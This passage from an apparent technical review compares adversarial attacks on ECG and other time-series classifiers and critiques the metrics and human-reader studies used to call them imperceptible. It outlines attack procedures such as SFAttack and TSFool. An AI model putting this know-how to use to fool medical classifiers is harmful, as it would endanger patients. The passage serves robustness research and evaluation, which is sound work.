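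Each attack started from random noise and took 50 steps with the Adam optimiser. L-infinity measures only the largest change, so an optimiser tends to shrink the change to one sample while the change to another grows. Wessell therefore followed Carlini and Wagner in penalising every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fell below it. The mixed distance is (1 − α) × L2 + α × Wasserstein, so α = 0 gives the L2 attack and α = 1 the Wasserstein attack.

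### The sweep of the penalty weight

Wessell varied the penalty weight c between 0.0005 and 20, attacking 100 test recordings at each setting. The success rate rose with c. For most combinations of dataset, network and distance metric, at least one value of c gave 100% success.

The multilayer perceptron was the hardest network to fool on all three datasets. On ECG5000, the Wasserstein attack reached 90% against it and the L-infinity attack about 70%. The thesis gives both 70% and 80% for the L2 attack. Wessell suggests that dropout, which switches off random units during training, may have made this network more robust, but didn't retrain it without dropout to check.

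The Wasserstein attack also reached 100% at much lower values of c than the other two. Wessell had no explanation for this, but thought it might help an attacker who has no time to search for a good c. Much of the difference may come from the scale of each distance. The attack minimises distance + c × penalty, so if one formula gives values ten times smaller than another for similar perturbations, a c ten times smaller gives the two terms the same relative weight. The c at which an attack succeeds is therefore a poor measure of its efficiency. The search over c also stopped at about 20 for every distance, which may have limited the L2 and L-infinity attacks on ECG5000.

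A small trial on recordings of spoken digits gave a similar ranking. The L2 attack reached 69% and the Wasserstein and mixed attacks each reached 77%, though Wessell warns that the attacks may have needed more tuning.

### Scoring every attack on every distance

To compare sizes, Wessell picked a setting of each attack with a success rate between 89% and 95%, and averaged the distances over the successful examples. There were a few exceptions. All the attacks on the ECG5000 perceptron were compared near 70%, and two mixed attacks on the ECGFiveDays perceptron fell outside the range. These are the results for the small convolutional network on ECG200:

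| Attack minimises | L2 | Wasserstein | Fréchet | L1 | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.214 | 0.064 | 4.414 |
| L-infinity | 0.029 | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.147 | 10.286 |
| Wasserstein | 0.079 | 0.006 | 0.566 | 0.197 | 12.386 |
| Mixed, α = 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.272 | 0.080 | 5.201 |
| Mixed, α = 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.302 | 0.090 | 5.731 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.251 | 0.074 | 5.001 |
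| Mixed, α = 0.75 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.357 | 0.120 | 7.389 |
| Mixed, α = 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.280 | 0.097 | 6.542 |

The L2 attack scores less than a sixth of what the Wasserstein attack does on L2, but more than six times as much on the Wasserstein distance. Which attack looks subtler therefore depends on which distance is reported.

An attack tends to beat others on the distance it minimises, so scoring it by that distance alone is circular. Such a result shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the distance matches what a cardiologist would notice or that changes small under that distance preserve the diagnosis.

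The pattern holds across the twelve pairs of network and dataset. Among the three attacks that minimise a single distance, the Wasserstein attack has the lowest Wasserstein score in all twelve pairs, and the L2 attack has the lowest L2 score in eight and ties in a ninth. The thesis has no L-infinity column, but the Fréchet distance is similar because it also depends on the largest gap. The L-infinity attack has the lowest Fréchet score in eleven of the twelve pairs.

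Scoring attacks on a distance that none of them minimised avoids the most direct form of circularity. Wessell's tables have two such columns, L1 and DTW, and the L2 attack has the lowest score of the three attacks in both columns for all twelve pairs. But neither distance is a neutral test of the L2 attack, because both, like L2, add up differences in value. An attack that keeps the sample-by-sample changes small will therefore usually do well on all three distances. Wessell also asked medical professionals to judge the altered heartbeats, a check that doesn't depend on any formula.

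The columns have different scales, so only values within a column can be compared. The L2 attack has a Fréchet score of 0.214, an L1 score of 0.064 and an L2 score of 0.012. The L1 and L2 scores can't be full norms, because both are smaller than the Fréchet score, and the Fréchet distance can't exceed the largest single change, which can't exceed either norm. They would fit averages per sample, with squared changes in the L2 column.

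The Wasserstein column has the same problem as the thesis's example of two similar curves. If both columns are averages per sample, the running-total formula limits the L1 score to twice the Wasserstein score, but the Wasserstein attack scores 0.197 on L1 and 0.006 on Wasserstein. These scores would again fit a formula that compares values regardless of their order. Wessell's results for "Wasserstein" may therefore not apply to the formula in the thesis.

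### Why matching the success rate is fairer

A matched-success comparison tunes attacks to the same success rate before comparing their perturbation sizes. Without this matching, average sizes can mislead. Suppose ten recordings need changes of size 1, 2, 3, up to 10 before the classifier errs, and two attacks always find the smallest change within their size limits. The first attack is limited to size 5, so it succeeds on half the recordings, with an average size of 3. The second is limited to size 10, so it succeeds on all of them, with an average size of 5.5. The higher average makes the second attack look worse, although it does just as well on the five recordings where both succeed.

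Once an attack flips the classification of every recording, raising c further can only enlarge the perturbations. Wessell therefore chose a range of success rates just below 100%.

Separate tuning is one of several factors that can still affect the comparison when success rates match. Each attack needs its own c, and where several settings had the same success rate, Wessell kept the one with the smallest distances. An attack with more settings to choose from therefore had a better chance of achieving small distances. This favored the mixed attack, which also had five intermediate values of α.

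In eight of the twelve pairs, at least one mixed attack scored lower on L2 than the attack that minimised only L2. A perfect L2 attack could never score higher on L2 than a mixed attack that flipped the same recordings, so at least some of those eight results must reflect imperfect optimisation or differences in which recordings each attack flipped. This weakens Wessell's tentative conclusion that mixed attacks are better in most cases.

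The mixed attacks in the table also indicate how noisy the results are. As α goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, the L2 score rises from 0.022 to 0.047, then falls to 0.028. The L2 and L-infinity attacks score 0.012 and 0.029 in the same column, a difference about as large as these swings. Wessell suggests that a lucky random start may have made one mixed perturbation look better than another. Repeating each attack from several random starts would show how much of the difference is due to luck.

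Some of the starting noise may also have survived in the Wasserstein attack's perturbations. In five of the twelve pairs, the attack's L1 score lies between 0.114 and 0.120, even though the networks and datasets differ. Leftover noise that the Wasserstein distance barely penalised would explain this. The starting noise was probably much weaker than in the thesis's pseudocode, which draws it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Fifty Adam steps at the stated rate of 0.01 can move a sample by only about 0.5, too little to turn such noise into the small perturbations in the tables.

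Each attack's distance results also leave out the recordings it couldn't flip, which probably needed the largest changes. At success rates between 89% and 95%, that is 5 to 11 recordings in every hundred. Two attacks with 90% success may also have failed on different recordings, so the recordings both flipped could be as few as 80 in every hundred. Comparing the attacks only on those recordings would remove that difference but still leave out the hard cases.

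Recordings that the classifier already gets wrong can also distort the average distance. Wessell attacked all 100 test recordings in ECG200, but the small convolutional network classifies only 83% of them correctly, and the thesis doesn't describe removing the other 17. If these were counted as successful attacks, they would have needed almost no change and lowered the average. Reporting the smallest successful change for each correctly classified recording would solve this problem and several of the others.

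### Results of the DTW-based attack

Belkhouja and colleagues tested their DTW-based attack in 2022 without matching success rates. They reported results on five UCR datasets: AtrialFibrillation, Epilepsy, Heartbeat and two movement datasets, ERing and RacketSports. With full access to the target, a one-dimensional convolutional network, the attack made it assign the chosen wrong label to every recording.

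That rate doesn't show that the changes were small. The attack adds a distance term to its objective but doesn't enforce a limit. With the weights used in the experiments, the term is half the distance along the chosen pairing minus half the sample-by-sample distance. A signal with distances of 3 and 5 gets the same value as one with distances of 13 and 15, so the term can favour a gap between the two distances without keeping either small. Belkhouja and colleagues also observed that the attack usually produced the wrong label first and reduced the DTW term afterwards.

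Belkhouja and colleagues then tested the same adversarial examples on other networks, which they had not queried to create them. One network had a different architecture. Three had been trained on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack, and another had used stability training, which teaches a network to give similar answers for slightly altered inputs. The examples fooled these networks in most cases. They take this as support for their theorem that L2 attacks miss some adversarial examples.

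The result shows that those defences failed against this attack, but it is weaker evidence that time warping was the reason. The objective pushes examples away from the original in sample-by-sample distance, while the hardened networks were trained on examples close to it. An ordinary PGD attack might fool them too if it were allowed the same L2 distance. Running that attack as a control would separate the effect of warping from the effect of perturbation size.

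Another experiment supports the narrower claim that the method finds many different adversarial examples for one recording. Belkhouja and colleagues ran the attack repeatedly with different random pairings and measured the share of results that were unlike all the others. With an L2 threshold of 0.1, the share was 87% for AtrialFibrillation and 92% to 93% for the other four datasets. With a DTW threshold of 0.1, it was 96% to 98%. This variety is useful for training a defence, but it has no bearing on whether DTW is a better measure of similarity.

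As the attack ran on ECG200, the best DTW pairing between the original and altered signals moved steadily towards the random pairing that the attack had chosen. This suggests that the shortcut of fixing a pairing often works well in practice, although the two pairings don't have to match.

### Limiting where and how fast the signal changes

An attack can also restrict which parts of a signal it changes. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, combined two such restrictions. The first concentrates the perturbation on a shapelet, the stretch of signal that best separates one class from the others. The second removes slow changes, on the view that people notice a shift in level more easily than a fine oscillation. The attack, called SFAttack, works as follows:

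1. Find the best shapelet for each class, with a length of half the recording.
2. Compute the gradient that pushes the classifier towards a similar class.
3. Scale the gradient so that the part outside the shapelet has a tenth of the strength of the part inside.
4. Split the result into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, delete the lowest quarter and convert the rest back into a signal.
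5. Add this to the recording, and repeat for ten rounds.

Gu and colleagues used three UCR datasets covering heartbeats, hand gestures and speech sounds. They attacked two neural networks, TCN and InceptionTime, and MiniRocket, a fast classifier that applies a simple linear model to a fixed set of filters. The six baselines included the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and an earlier attack designed to produce smooth perturbations. Here are some of the results for TCN on the heartbeat data:

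| Attack | Success rate | L2 | DTW | Low-frequency content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 76.23% | 15.82 | 215.74 | 4.86 |
| PGD | 84.63% | 13.28 | 194.32 | 4.10 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.76% | 15.67 | 201.47 | 5.49 |
| SFAttack | 83.47% | 10.34 | 150.50 | 2.27 |

SFAttack had the lowest values on all three distance metrics for every combination of dataset and classifier, and the highest success rate in six of the nine combinations. Gu and colleagues report an average L2 reduction of about 17.4%.

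Every attack had the same nominal budget of 0.25, and the baselines otherwise kept their published settings, so the attacks were not compared at matched success rates. However, the success rates of PGD and SFAttack differ by just over one percentage point in the table, and SFAttack's L2 distance is 22% lower. That comparison is more informative than one with the fast gradient sign method, whose success rate was seven points lower.

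The low-frequency score is circular, because the attack deletes low frequencies. The score would be zero if it covered the same frequencies as the filter, so the two probably have different cut-offs. Gu and colleagues treat low-frequency changes as more visible, whereas Chen and colleagues based their smoothness metric on the opposite assumption. A fine oscillation therefore scores well on the low-frequency metric and badly on the smoothness metric, and neither score can show which assumption is right.

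Gu and colleagues provide clearer evidence by removing one component of the attack at a time. On the heartbeat data with InceptionTime, the full attack had a success rate of 82.60% and an L2 distance of 13.25. Replacing the shapelets with random stretches of the same length changed these to 81.93% and 15.28, and removing the frequency filter changed them to 82.46% and 14.67. The success rates barely differ, so this is close to a matched comparison, and it suggests that choosing the right stretch of signal allows a smaller perturbation.

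The distances are hard to interpret. If the budget of 0.25 limited L2 distance, every L2 value in the study would exceed it. A limit of 0.25 on each sample doesn't fit either, because a one-step attack would then need a recording of about 4,000 samples to reach the reported L2 distance of 15.82. Recordings in the two-class heartbeat datasets in Wessell's thesis have 96 and 136 samples. The one-step attack also moves every sample by the full budget, so its L2 distance should be the same for every network, but on the heartbeat data it was 15.82 for TCN and 17.91 for InceptionTime. Without an explanation of the scale, the figures support at most rankings within the study.

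### Success and perceptibility in tabular data

Two studies published in 2026 measured both success and perceptibility in other kinds of data. The larger comparison of distances, *TabAttackBench* by He, Ouyang and colleagues, uses tabular data, where each input is a row of features such as age and income. It ran five attacks on four models and eleven datasets, with random noise as a baseline. Three of the attacks limit the L-infinity distance: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and PGD. The other two, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, minimise L2. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest point where the model's answer should change.

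They measured perceptibility with four of the seven properties proposed in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024): the L2 distance, the share of features that changed, the share of altered rows that are statistical outliers, and the size of each change relative to how much that feature normally varies. No people judged the rows, so "imperceptible" here means a low score on these formulas.

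In general, the L-infinity attacks succeeded more often, and the L2 attacks stayed closer to the original inputs. On Adult, an income dataset, the fast gradient sign method, an L-infinity attack, fooled logistic regression on 99.97% of rows at an average L2 distance of 1.96. Of the L2 attacks, DeepFool succeeded on 83% of rows at an average distance of 0.41, and Carlini-Wagner on 20% at 0.05.

Part of this trade-off comes from how He and colleagues calculated their results. Their success rate is the share of all rows that the model misclassifies after the attack, including those it misclassified before. On jm1, a software-defect dataset, logistic regression has an accuracy of 80.75%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack has a success rate of 19.25% with an average L2 distance of zero. The two percentages add up to 100%, so almost certainly the attack changed nothing and its counted successes were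 the model's existing errors. The average distance also covers every row, so an attack that often returns the original row has a misleadingly small average. Wessell's averages cover only successful attacks, which avoids this second problem.

The Higgs physics dataset allows a cleaner comparison because the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool all reached a 100% success rate against logistic regression. Their average L2 distances were 1.29, 0.059 and 0.014, respectively. The largest distance is about 90 times the smallest, so success rate can't be used to measure perceptibility.

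The gap reflects the attack budget as well as the distance metric. He et al. gave the L-infinity attacks a common budget of 0.3, the value at which success most often levelled off across their experiments. For this model and dataset, success had already levelled off at 0.07. With 28 features, a budget of 0.07 limits the L2 distance to 0.07 × √28 = 0.37, which is less than a third of the reported value but still about 26 times DeepFool's.

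All of the L-infinity attacks in the benchmark use a fixed perturbation budget, while both L2 attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The benchmark therefore varies the type of attack along with the distance. Wessell's design is better in this respect because it uses the same Carlini-Wagner attack for every distance.

The Higgs result also shows that an attack designed to minimise a distance doesn't always find the smallest one. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool both minimise L2, but the Carlini-Wagner attack's average L2 distance was about four times as large. Logistic regression has a flat decision boundary, so DeepFool can calculate the shortest path to it exactly. The Carlini-Wagner attack has to search for that path and apparently stopped before finding it.

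Tuning also affected success. Against one of the transformer models, the basic iterative method's success rate fell from 100% to about 40% on one dataset as its budget grew. A larger budget can't make a classifier safer, so the drop came from the attack's settings. He et al. restored the high rates by taking more, smaller steps.

For each attack, they also correlated success rate with L2 distance across models and datasets. The correlation was weakly positive for four of the attacks, ranging from 0.08 for PGD to 0.34 for the basic iterative method. For DeepFool it was −0.54, so DeepFool tended to need smaller changes where it succeeded more often. An easily fooled classifier would produce this pattern, since a small change would be enough for most inputs.

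### Success and perceptibility in medical images

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report an even sharper separation in medical images. They ran seven attacks at five L-infinity budgets against seven networks, using four datasets of tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They made adversarial examples on each network and tested them on every network in the same family, which gave 3,500 configurations.

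Besides the success rate and L2, they calculated two common measures of image quality. The structural similarity index compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio expresses the average squared error on a logarithmic scale. Success had almost no correlation with L2 (0.03), structural similarity (−0.11) or the signal-to-noise ratio (−0.04). These three measures were strongly correlated with one another, partly because L2 and the signal-to-noise ratio both depend on the squared error, so their rank correlation would be −1.0 for any set of images.

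The near-zero correlations with success are less informative than they seem. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, without further training on the medical images, and counted any wrong answer after the attack as a success. A network that has never learned the medical labels will often be wrong without any attack. With nine tissue types, for example, random guessing would be wrong 89% of the time.

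This may be why the budget made so little difference. When it rose 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255 of the pixel range, attacks with full access succeeded between 93.1% and 94.1% of the time against convolutional networks and between 99.5% and 100% against transformers. A success rate that varies this little can't correlate strongly with the size of the perturbation. The attacks did have some effect, since iterative attacks with full access succeeded at least 97.7% of the time and the one-step attack 91.5%. But the error rate on unaltered images would be needed to tell how much of either figure the attack caused.

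Pooling the configurations can also hide a correlation between perturbation size and success, even if a larger budget helps against every network. The perturbation's size is the same whichever network receives the altered image, but success varies greatly with the network and dataset. On chest X-rays, examples passed from one convolutional network to another succeeded 52.8% of the time, while examples passed between transformers always succeeded. Calculating the correlation separately for each network and dataset, using only correctly classified images, would be a better test.

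## Studies in which people judge the altered signals

Some researchers have shown altered ECGs to doctors and volunteers because no formula can determine whether a person would notice a change. They asked which altered trace looks closer to the original, whether an altered trace looks like a real recording, and whether a doctor would still give the same diagnosis. Papers call a perturbation "imperceptible" based on the answer to any one of these questions, but the answers can differ. For example, another patient's ECG looks real but may lead to a different diagnosis.

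*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a method for testing whether people notice alterations to photographs, defines an adversarial example by two separate conditions. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and they must rate altered images as looking about as unmodified as real ones.

Four studies of attacks on ECG classifiers used human readers. Chen and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Wessell each conducted one. The fourth is in *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022), which presents an attack on recurrent networks, which process a signal one time step at a time.

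| Study | Looks closer? | Looks real? | Same diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 57 lay readers | not asked | 3 cardiologists |
| Han and colleagues | not asked | 2 clinicians | 2 clinicians |
| Wessell | not asked | 6 medical professionals | not asked |
| Wang, Du and colleagues | 65 volunteers | not asked | 65 volunteers, indirectly |

### Which altered trace looks closer

Chen and colleagues ran their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with three distances: the squared L2 distance, their smoothness metric, and the smoothness metric plus 0.01 times the squared L2 distance. They attacked only recordings that the network had classified correctly, 360 from each of the three rhythm classes and 220 noisy ones, and aimed each recording at all three wrong labels. They therefore ran 3,900 attacks per distance, all with the same optimiser and settings. The printed percentages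 imply that the L2 attack failed 31 times, the smoothness attack once and the mixture never. Because more than 99% of attacks succeeded with every distance, the comparison between them depends on how the traces look.

In one printed example, the attacks change the classifier's label from atrial fibrillation to "normal". The signal altered using the L2 distance has runs of small peaks that a heart could hardly produce, while the one altered using the smoothness metric changes gradually. A version made with Soft-DTW has suspicious spikes. The reader study needed 600 examples per distance, and Soft-DTW was too slow to produce them.

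The lay readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each trial showed an original ECG and two altered versions, each made with a different distance metric, and readers chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each trial, and each of the three pairings had 600 trials, for a total of 9,000 votes. Readers chose the smoothness version over the L2 version in 81.34% of trials, the mixture over L2 in 84%, and smoothness over the mixture in 59.67%.

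These are shares of trials won by a majority, and the share of individual votes is lower. Against L2, the smoothness version won 58.67% of its trials with four or five votes and 22.67% with three, so it received between 64% and 78% of individual votes. If every reader independently had a 68% chance of preferring it, it would win about 81% of trials.

The distances themselves don't easily explain the result for the mixture. In a 9,000-sample recording, the smoothness term can't be more than about 4 times the average squared change, while 0.01 times the squared L2 distance is 90 times that average. The L2 term makes up at least 95% of the mixture, so the mixture is nearly the same as L2 with a hundredth of the weight. If Chen and colleagues had tuned the penalty weight separately for each distance, the two attacks should have produced nearly identical traces and split the votes evenly. Either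 their code scales the terms differently from the printed formulas, or much of the preference came from the balance between distance and penalty. That balance could also have affected the main comparison between smoothness and L2.

The study shows that people can rank altered ECGs by how close they look to the original, and that they strongly preferred the smoothness-based versions made with these settings. It can't show that the changes were invisible, because a reader can pick the closer of two traces even when both look obviously wrong.

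Wang, Du and colleagues argue that the smallest perturbation isn't always the least noticeable, because an altered trace should also fit in with other traces of its class. Their attack works as follows:

1. Find a recording that the network already gets wrong although it resembles others of its class.
2. Take the most similar recording of the same class that the network gets right.
3. Move the second recording towards the first until the network's answer is about to change.
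4. Add a little random noise to push it over the boundary.

Sixty-five volunteers, aged 18 to 60, compared seven pairs of altered heartbeats from ECG200. In each pair, both heartbeats were altered from the same original, one with TSFool and the other with PGD. The volunteers chose which one better fitted a set of recordings from the original class. TSFool received 396 of the 455 votes and PGD 45, with 14 neutral, and TSFool received the most votes for every pair.

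However, the attacks' perturbations differed greatly in size. PGD ran at a default budget of 0.3. On the recordings that TSFool selects, PGD's average perturbation across ten datasets was 45.12% of the range of the data, against 4.63% for TSFool. This roughly tenfold difference could explain the votes, regardless of how well a trace fits its class. The Carlini-Wagner attack, at 5.65% on the same recordings, would have been a closer match in size to TSFool.

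The same objection applies to the DTW comparison. On ECG200, the average DTW distance between the original and altered heartbeats was 0.64 for TSFool and 1.17 for PGD. DTW therefore ranks TSFool as the subtler attack, as the volunteers did, but L2 probably would too. Testing DTW as a model of human judgement would require showing volunteers pairs that DTW and L2 rank in opposite orders.

### Whether the altered trace looks real

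Han and colleagues developed their smooth attack because plain PGD leaves square waves in the trace. PGD moves every sample by the same amount at each step, so neighbouring samples that keep moving in the same direction reach the limit together and form a flat plateau. Where neighbouring samples move in opposite directions, the perturbation can jump from one limit to the other. Han and colleagues expected a doctor to notice this pattern, which a heart doesn't produce.

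Han and colleagues' remedy was to replace each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. With a plain five-sample average, for example, a jump from −10 to 10 becomes the ramp −10, −6, −2, 2, 6, 10. They used bell-shaped weights over windows of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples (the longest covers 63 milliseconds) and averaged the five results. The weights in each window sum to 1, so the smoothed perturbation stays within the budget.

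Smoothing a finished perturbation could also remove what fools the network, so the attack includes the smoothing. Each step adjusts the raw perturbation to make its smoothed version better at fooling the network.

Two clinicians, one specialising in medicine and the other in cardiac electrophysiology, then tried to tell the original trace from the altered one in each of a series of pairs. In 100 pairs made with plain PGD, they were right 95% of the time on average. In 100 pairs made with the smooth attack, they were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reader would score 62% by recognising the altered trace in 24% of pairs and guessing the rest. Scoring 95% in the same way would require recognising it in 90% of pairs.

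Smoothing clearly made the changes harder to spot, but Han and colleagues' word "indistinguishable" is too strong. The electrophysiologist scored 65%, and someone guessing would get that score or higher in only about one test in 570. The other clinician's 59% could have come from guessing. In a 2020 Healio interview, *Safety reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings*, one of the researchers went further, saying that a human reviewer would see no difference between the two tracings.

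Alterations are also easier to spot in a side-by-side pair than in a single trace. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* (2022), Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli inspected their own altered ECGs by eye. They thought some typical examples would pass as ordinary noise unless the original was directly beside them. They left review by a panel of cardiologists to future work.

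Wessell showed 206 altered heartbeats and 13 natural ones to six medical professionals from Emory University Hospital, all with ECG experience. Each heartbeat appeared as a plain black line, without its original for comparison, and the professionals marked it as natural or computer-generated. The altered heartbeats came from seven versions of the attack, mostly at matched success rates of 90% to 95%.

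| Source of the heartbeat | Judgements | Called natural |
|---|---|---|
| L2 attack | 180 | 40.0% |
| L-infinity attack | 174 | 43.1% |
| Mixed, α = 0.1 | 180 | 42.2% |
| Mixed, α = 0.25 | 174 | 44.3% |
| Mixed, α = 0.75 | 180 | 43.3% |
| Mixed, α = 0.9 | 180 | 45.0% |
| Wasserstein attack | 168 | 45.8% |
| Real recording | 78 | 51.3% |

The Wasserstein attack did best and the L2 attack worst, but Wessell found no significant difference between the distance metrics. The thesis gives "confidence levels" of 0.2 for L2 against Wasserstein and 0.29 for L2 against the mixture with α = 0.9. These appear to be p-values, since recalculating from the printed averages and standard deviations gives 0.19 and 0.29. If L2 and Wasserstein examples looked equally natural, chance would produce a gap this large in about one study in five.

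A more basic problem is that the readers may not have been able to tell real heartbeats from altered ones, in which case their answers can't show which distance makes altered heartbeats look more real. They called 51.3% of the real heartbeats natural, about what guessing would give, and 43.4% of all the altered ones. This difference of eight percentage points could be due to chance.

One reader explained afterwards that physicians have very little experience with recordings of a single heartbeat. Wessell therefore recommends longer recordings and more examples. Wessell also suggests showing readers the natural heartbeat alongside the altered one and asking how much the altered one was manipulated. That design would remove some guesswork, but it would measure how close the altered heartbeat is to the natural one instead of how realistic it looks.

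*PPGFlowECG* (2025), a more recent study, tested the realism of ECGs generated from a pulse signal recorded with light. Five cardiologists tried to tell 50 real ECGs from 50 generated ones, and most scored close to 50%, though one reached 65%. The same cardiologists then looked for atrial fibrillation. Their average accuracy was 81% with the pulse signal alone, 87% with a generated ECG added and 89% with the real ECG added. The study shows how to test realism and diagnosis as separate tasks with the same readers, although it did not involve attacks on a classifier.

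### Whether the diagnosis stays the same

Chen and colleagues gave their three cardiologists a different task from the one they gave the lay readers. They picked 12 original recordings (six normal, three with atrial fibrillation and three with other rhythms) and made three altered versions of each, one per distance metric. Each cardiologist sorted the 48 shuffled traces into the four classes. All three gave every altered trace the same label as its original. One cardiologist classified an original labelled atrial fibrillation as another rhythm.

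The cardiologists noticed some of the changes and, according to Chen and colleagues, thought that instrument noise might have caused them. Most of the perturbation lay in the valleys between the peaks, while the cardiologists based their labels on the intervals from peak to peak, so the altered traces kept their diagnosis despite the visible changes.

The choice of distance metric made no difference to the labels, even though lay readers had strongly preferred the smoothness versions. But with only 12 originals, the test could have missed a real difference. If an attack changed the diagnosis of 22% of recordings, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no change in 12 recordings. Using three cardiologists shows how readers vary, but it doesn't enlarge the sample of recordings because they all judged the same ones.

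The choice of diagnoses also matters. Doctors can make many judgements about rhythm from peak-to-peak intervals alone, but to look for a heart attack they examine the ST segment, which lies between the peaks. A perturbation there could change how a doctor reads the ST segment without changing the rhythm label, and none of the four labels would have recorded the change.

Han and colleagues tested many more recordings but asked a weaker question. Their two clinicians judged whether the original and altered ECGs in each of 250 pairs came from the same class. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, so they saw a change of class in 1.4%. Clinicians who see two nearly identical curves side by side have an obvious reason to say yes, and the paper describes no control pairs in which the class really differed. Labelling shuffled traces, as Chen's cardiologists did, avoids this problem.

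In the first part of the *TSFool* study, 65 lay volunteers answered seven questions, each showing an altered heartbeat drawn against recordings from its original class and recordings from the class the network had assigned. Asked which class the heartbeat fitted better, they chose the original class in 258 of 455 votes and the wrong class in 164, with 33 neutral. The original class got more votes on five of the seven questions, but on one of the other two, 48 volunteers chose the wrong class. Wang, Du and colleagues take the overall result as support for their measure of fit. It also gives a reason to have experts check the labels, but the volunteers weren't asked the same question about the unaltered heartbeats, so there is no way to tell whether the attack caused the mismatch.

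In 2025, Jia and Liao deliberately made changes that a doctor could see. They argue that cardiologists would dismiss jittery noise as a technical fault, so a dangerous attack should resemble disease. Their universal perturbation changes most chest leads by up to 0.2 millivolts and produces what looks like a raised ST segment. Of the recordings it caused the network to misclassify, 90.2% were labelled as heart attacks. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found changes below the 0.2-millivolt limit consistent with plausible disease, and that the altered traces pass a "Visual Turing Test". They don't report how many cardiologists took part or how they scored.

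An altered trace may look real and still change a doctor's diagnosis. If a cardiologist, like the network, reads a healthy patient's altered trace as a heart attack, the case is closer to forgery than to an adversarial example. The harm to the patient could be just as serious, but counting such cases as classifier errors would exaggerate the classifier's weakness compared with human readers. A study could separate the two kinds of case by having cardiologists diagnose the altered traces without seeing the originals.

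*ECG-RSI* (2026) used a similar order for ECGs edited to change one measurement, such as heart rate. Two physicians first assessed the shape of 240 edited recordings without knowing the intended change, then compared each with its original. They scored the shape as consistent in 86% of cases, and the features that the edit should have left alone stayed the same in 79%. These edits weren't attacks either, but a study of adversarial examples could use the same stages.

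### How many readers and recordings are enough

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that two things look alike or that the study was too small to detect a difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore require an equivalence test before anyone calls an attack imperceptible. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would be negligible, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Fazlija and colleagues used a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real) and set the limit at 0.2 points.

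The paper recommends about 50 participants per attack, each rating 50 real and 50 altered images. It tested six attacks on photographs with 346 participants in total, and none of the attacks passed. The analysis also accounts for some participants being more suspicious than others and some images looking stranger than others.

Wessell's data can't support a claim of equivalence. If every judgement is treated as independent, a 90% interval for the gap between real heartbeats and L2 examples runs from about 0 to 22 percentage points. The comparison between distances is just as uncertain. A study would need about 1,100 independent judgements per distance, over six times as many as Wessell collected, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 40.0% and 45.8%.

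Adding readers doesn't make up for having few recordings. The 455 votes in each part of the *TSFool* study concern only seven questions, so one unusual heartbeat affects 65 votes. If each question counts once, TSFool's wins over PGD on all seven are unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.016), but the original class's five wins out of seven could easily be. Chen's lay readers cast 9,000 votes on far more recordings, but there were only 57 of them.

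### Expert and lay readers

Lay readers are easier to recruit and need no medical knowledge to compare curves, but it is less certain that they pay attention. Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people to their first experiment, and 74 remained after dropouts and checks of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Chen and colleagues limited each person to 60 trials per comparison but describe no attention checks.

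Cardiologists and lay readers look for different things in an ECG. Han and colleagues suggest that people resist small perturbations because they rely on coarse features, such as the interval between beats and the shape of the P wave. A lay reader comparing two curves may give a hundred tiny bumps the same importance as one missing P wave, whereas a cardiologist would attribute the bumps to the equipment and change the diagnosis because of the missing P wave. None of the four ECG studies tested both groups on the same question, so the lay preference for smooth perturbations may not hold among cardiologists.

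Who is qualified to judge an altered signal depends on the type of signal. The features a neurologist looks for in an EEG differ from those that matter in an ECG. For a movement sensor, the true label is what the wearer was doing, and a video can establish that better than a person reading the signal.

### Whether anyone looks at the trace

In much automated monitoring, no person sees most of the recordings. Han and colleagues expected consumer devices to run millions of ECG tests a week. When no one looks at the signal, an attack with obvious square waves can do as much harm as a smooth one.

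Whether a person looks at a recording may also depend on the classifier's answer. If a service sends only abnormal results to a doctor, an attack that changes the label of a normal rhythm to "atrial fibrillation" sends the trace to a doctor, who may correct the error. An attack that makes the classifier label an abnormal rhythm as normal keeps the trace away from the doctor, so its appearance hardly matters. Appearance matters more when an insurer or a trial auditor examines the recordings later. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the *Nature Medicine* version of their study, Han, Hu and colleagues advise particular care where someone has an incentive to cause a misclassification.

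A classifier's new answer is a mistake only if the correct diagnosis stayed the same after the signal was altered, so a tester needs to know whether it did, even if nobody looks at the signal.

To test whether software could detect altered signals, Wang, Du and colleagues ran four anomaly detectors on examples from ten datasets. The detectors flagged 49% to 71% of the PGD examples and 8% to 32% of the TSFool examples. They flagged 7% to 34% of the examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was not in the volunteers' comparison. Carlini-Wagner, an ordinary attack with small perturbations, therefore evaded these detectors about as well as TSFool, which is designed to make altered signals blend in with their class.

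## Experiments on attack settings: budgets, steps, tuning and data scaling

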